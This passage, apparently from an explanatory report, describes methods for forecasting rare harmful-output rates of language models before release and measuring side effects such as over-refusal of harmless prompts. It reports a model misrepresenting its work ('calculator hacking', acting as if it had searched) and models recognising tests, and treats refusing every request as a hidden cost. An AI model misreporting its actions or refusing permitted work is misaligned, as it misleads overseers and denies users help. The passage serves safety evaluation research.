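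4. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ to forecast the worst of $n$ prompts in deployment.

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of $p$ by the same proportion. If the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$, the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The worst in 100,000 should then fail with probability $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, even though no tested prompt had a failure probability near that.

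Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among up to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, which takes about 500 samples for a rate near 1 in 10,000. They also predicted the worst case on unseen prompts well.

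Both papers drew test and deployment prompts from the same source, but small differences between prompts can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without attempting an attack. One rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail badly even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Rare kinds of prompt can cause this, because a line fitted to common kinds contains no information about rare ones. When the test prompts in the password task came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from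 the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the line. This reduced the squared error about sixtyfold in the original password task, but it requires samples of the deployment prompts.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of misbehaviour rates on real OpenAI releases. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.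 The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, but they were better where rates had changed substantially.

The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with prompts from 2023–2024 and 1.75 with recent ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) also found that recent evaluations predict later performance better than scores pooled over time. However, the largest errors in Williams and colleagues' work came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Realistic prompts also make a test harder to recognise. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of rollouts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

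Simulation still relies on counting failures, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. A developer has to extrapolate to estimate rates this low, and should first test the method by fitting it to older prompts and forecasting the failure rate on newer ones, or by fitting it to all but one kind of prompt and forecasting the rate on that kind. If those forecasts are too low, the forecast for deployment probably is too.

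### Side effects to measure

A policy that refuses every request would pass all these failure tests. Evaluators should therefore also use the same rollouts to measure how much performance the policy has lost, starting with its average reward according to the independent judge.

Measuring refusals requires a separate set of harmless prompts, including some that look harmful, such as questions about safe drug doses. A rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4% would barely change the average reward, but 2,000 prompts are enough to detect it, because they would produce about 80 refusals instead of 40.

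To check fluency, the developer can measure the perplexity of the policy's answers under a separate language model. Repetitive text often has low perplexity, so people should also read a sample. To check diversity, the developer can draw ten answers to each prompt before and after training and count how many differ in content.

The position in the answer at which these measurements are taken matters. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on toxic prompts, a KL penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour was applied to the first generated token, which came before the reply itself, and the models' replies collapsed. When the penalty was applied to the first token of the reply, the models still answered normally.
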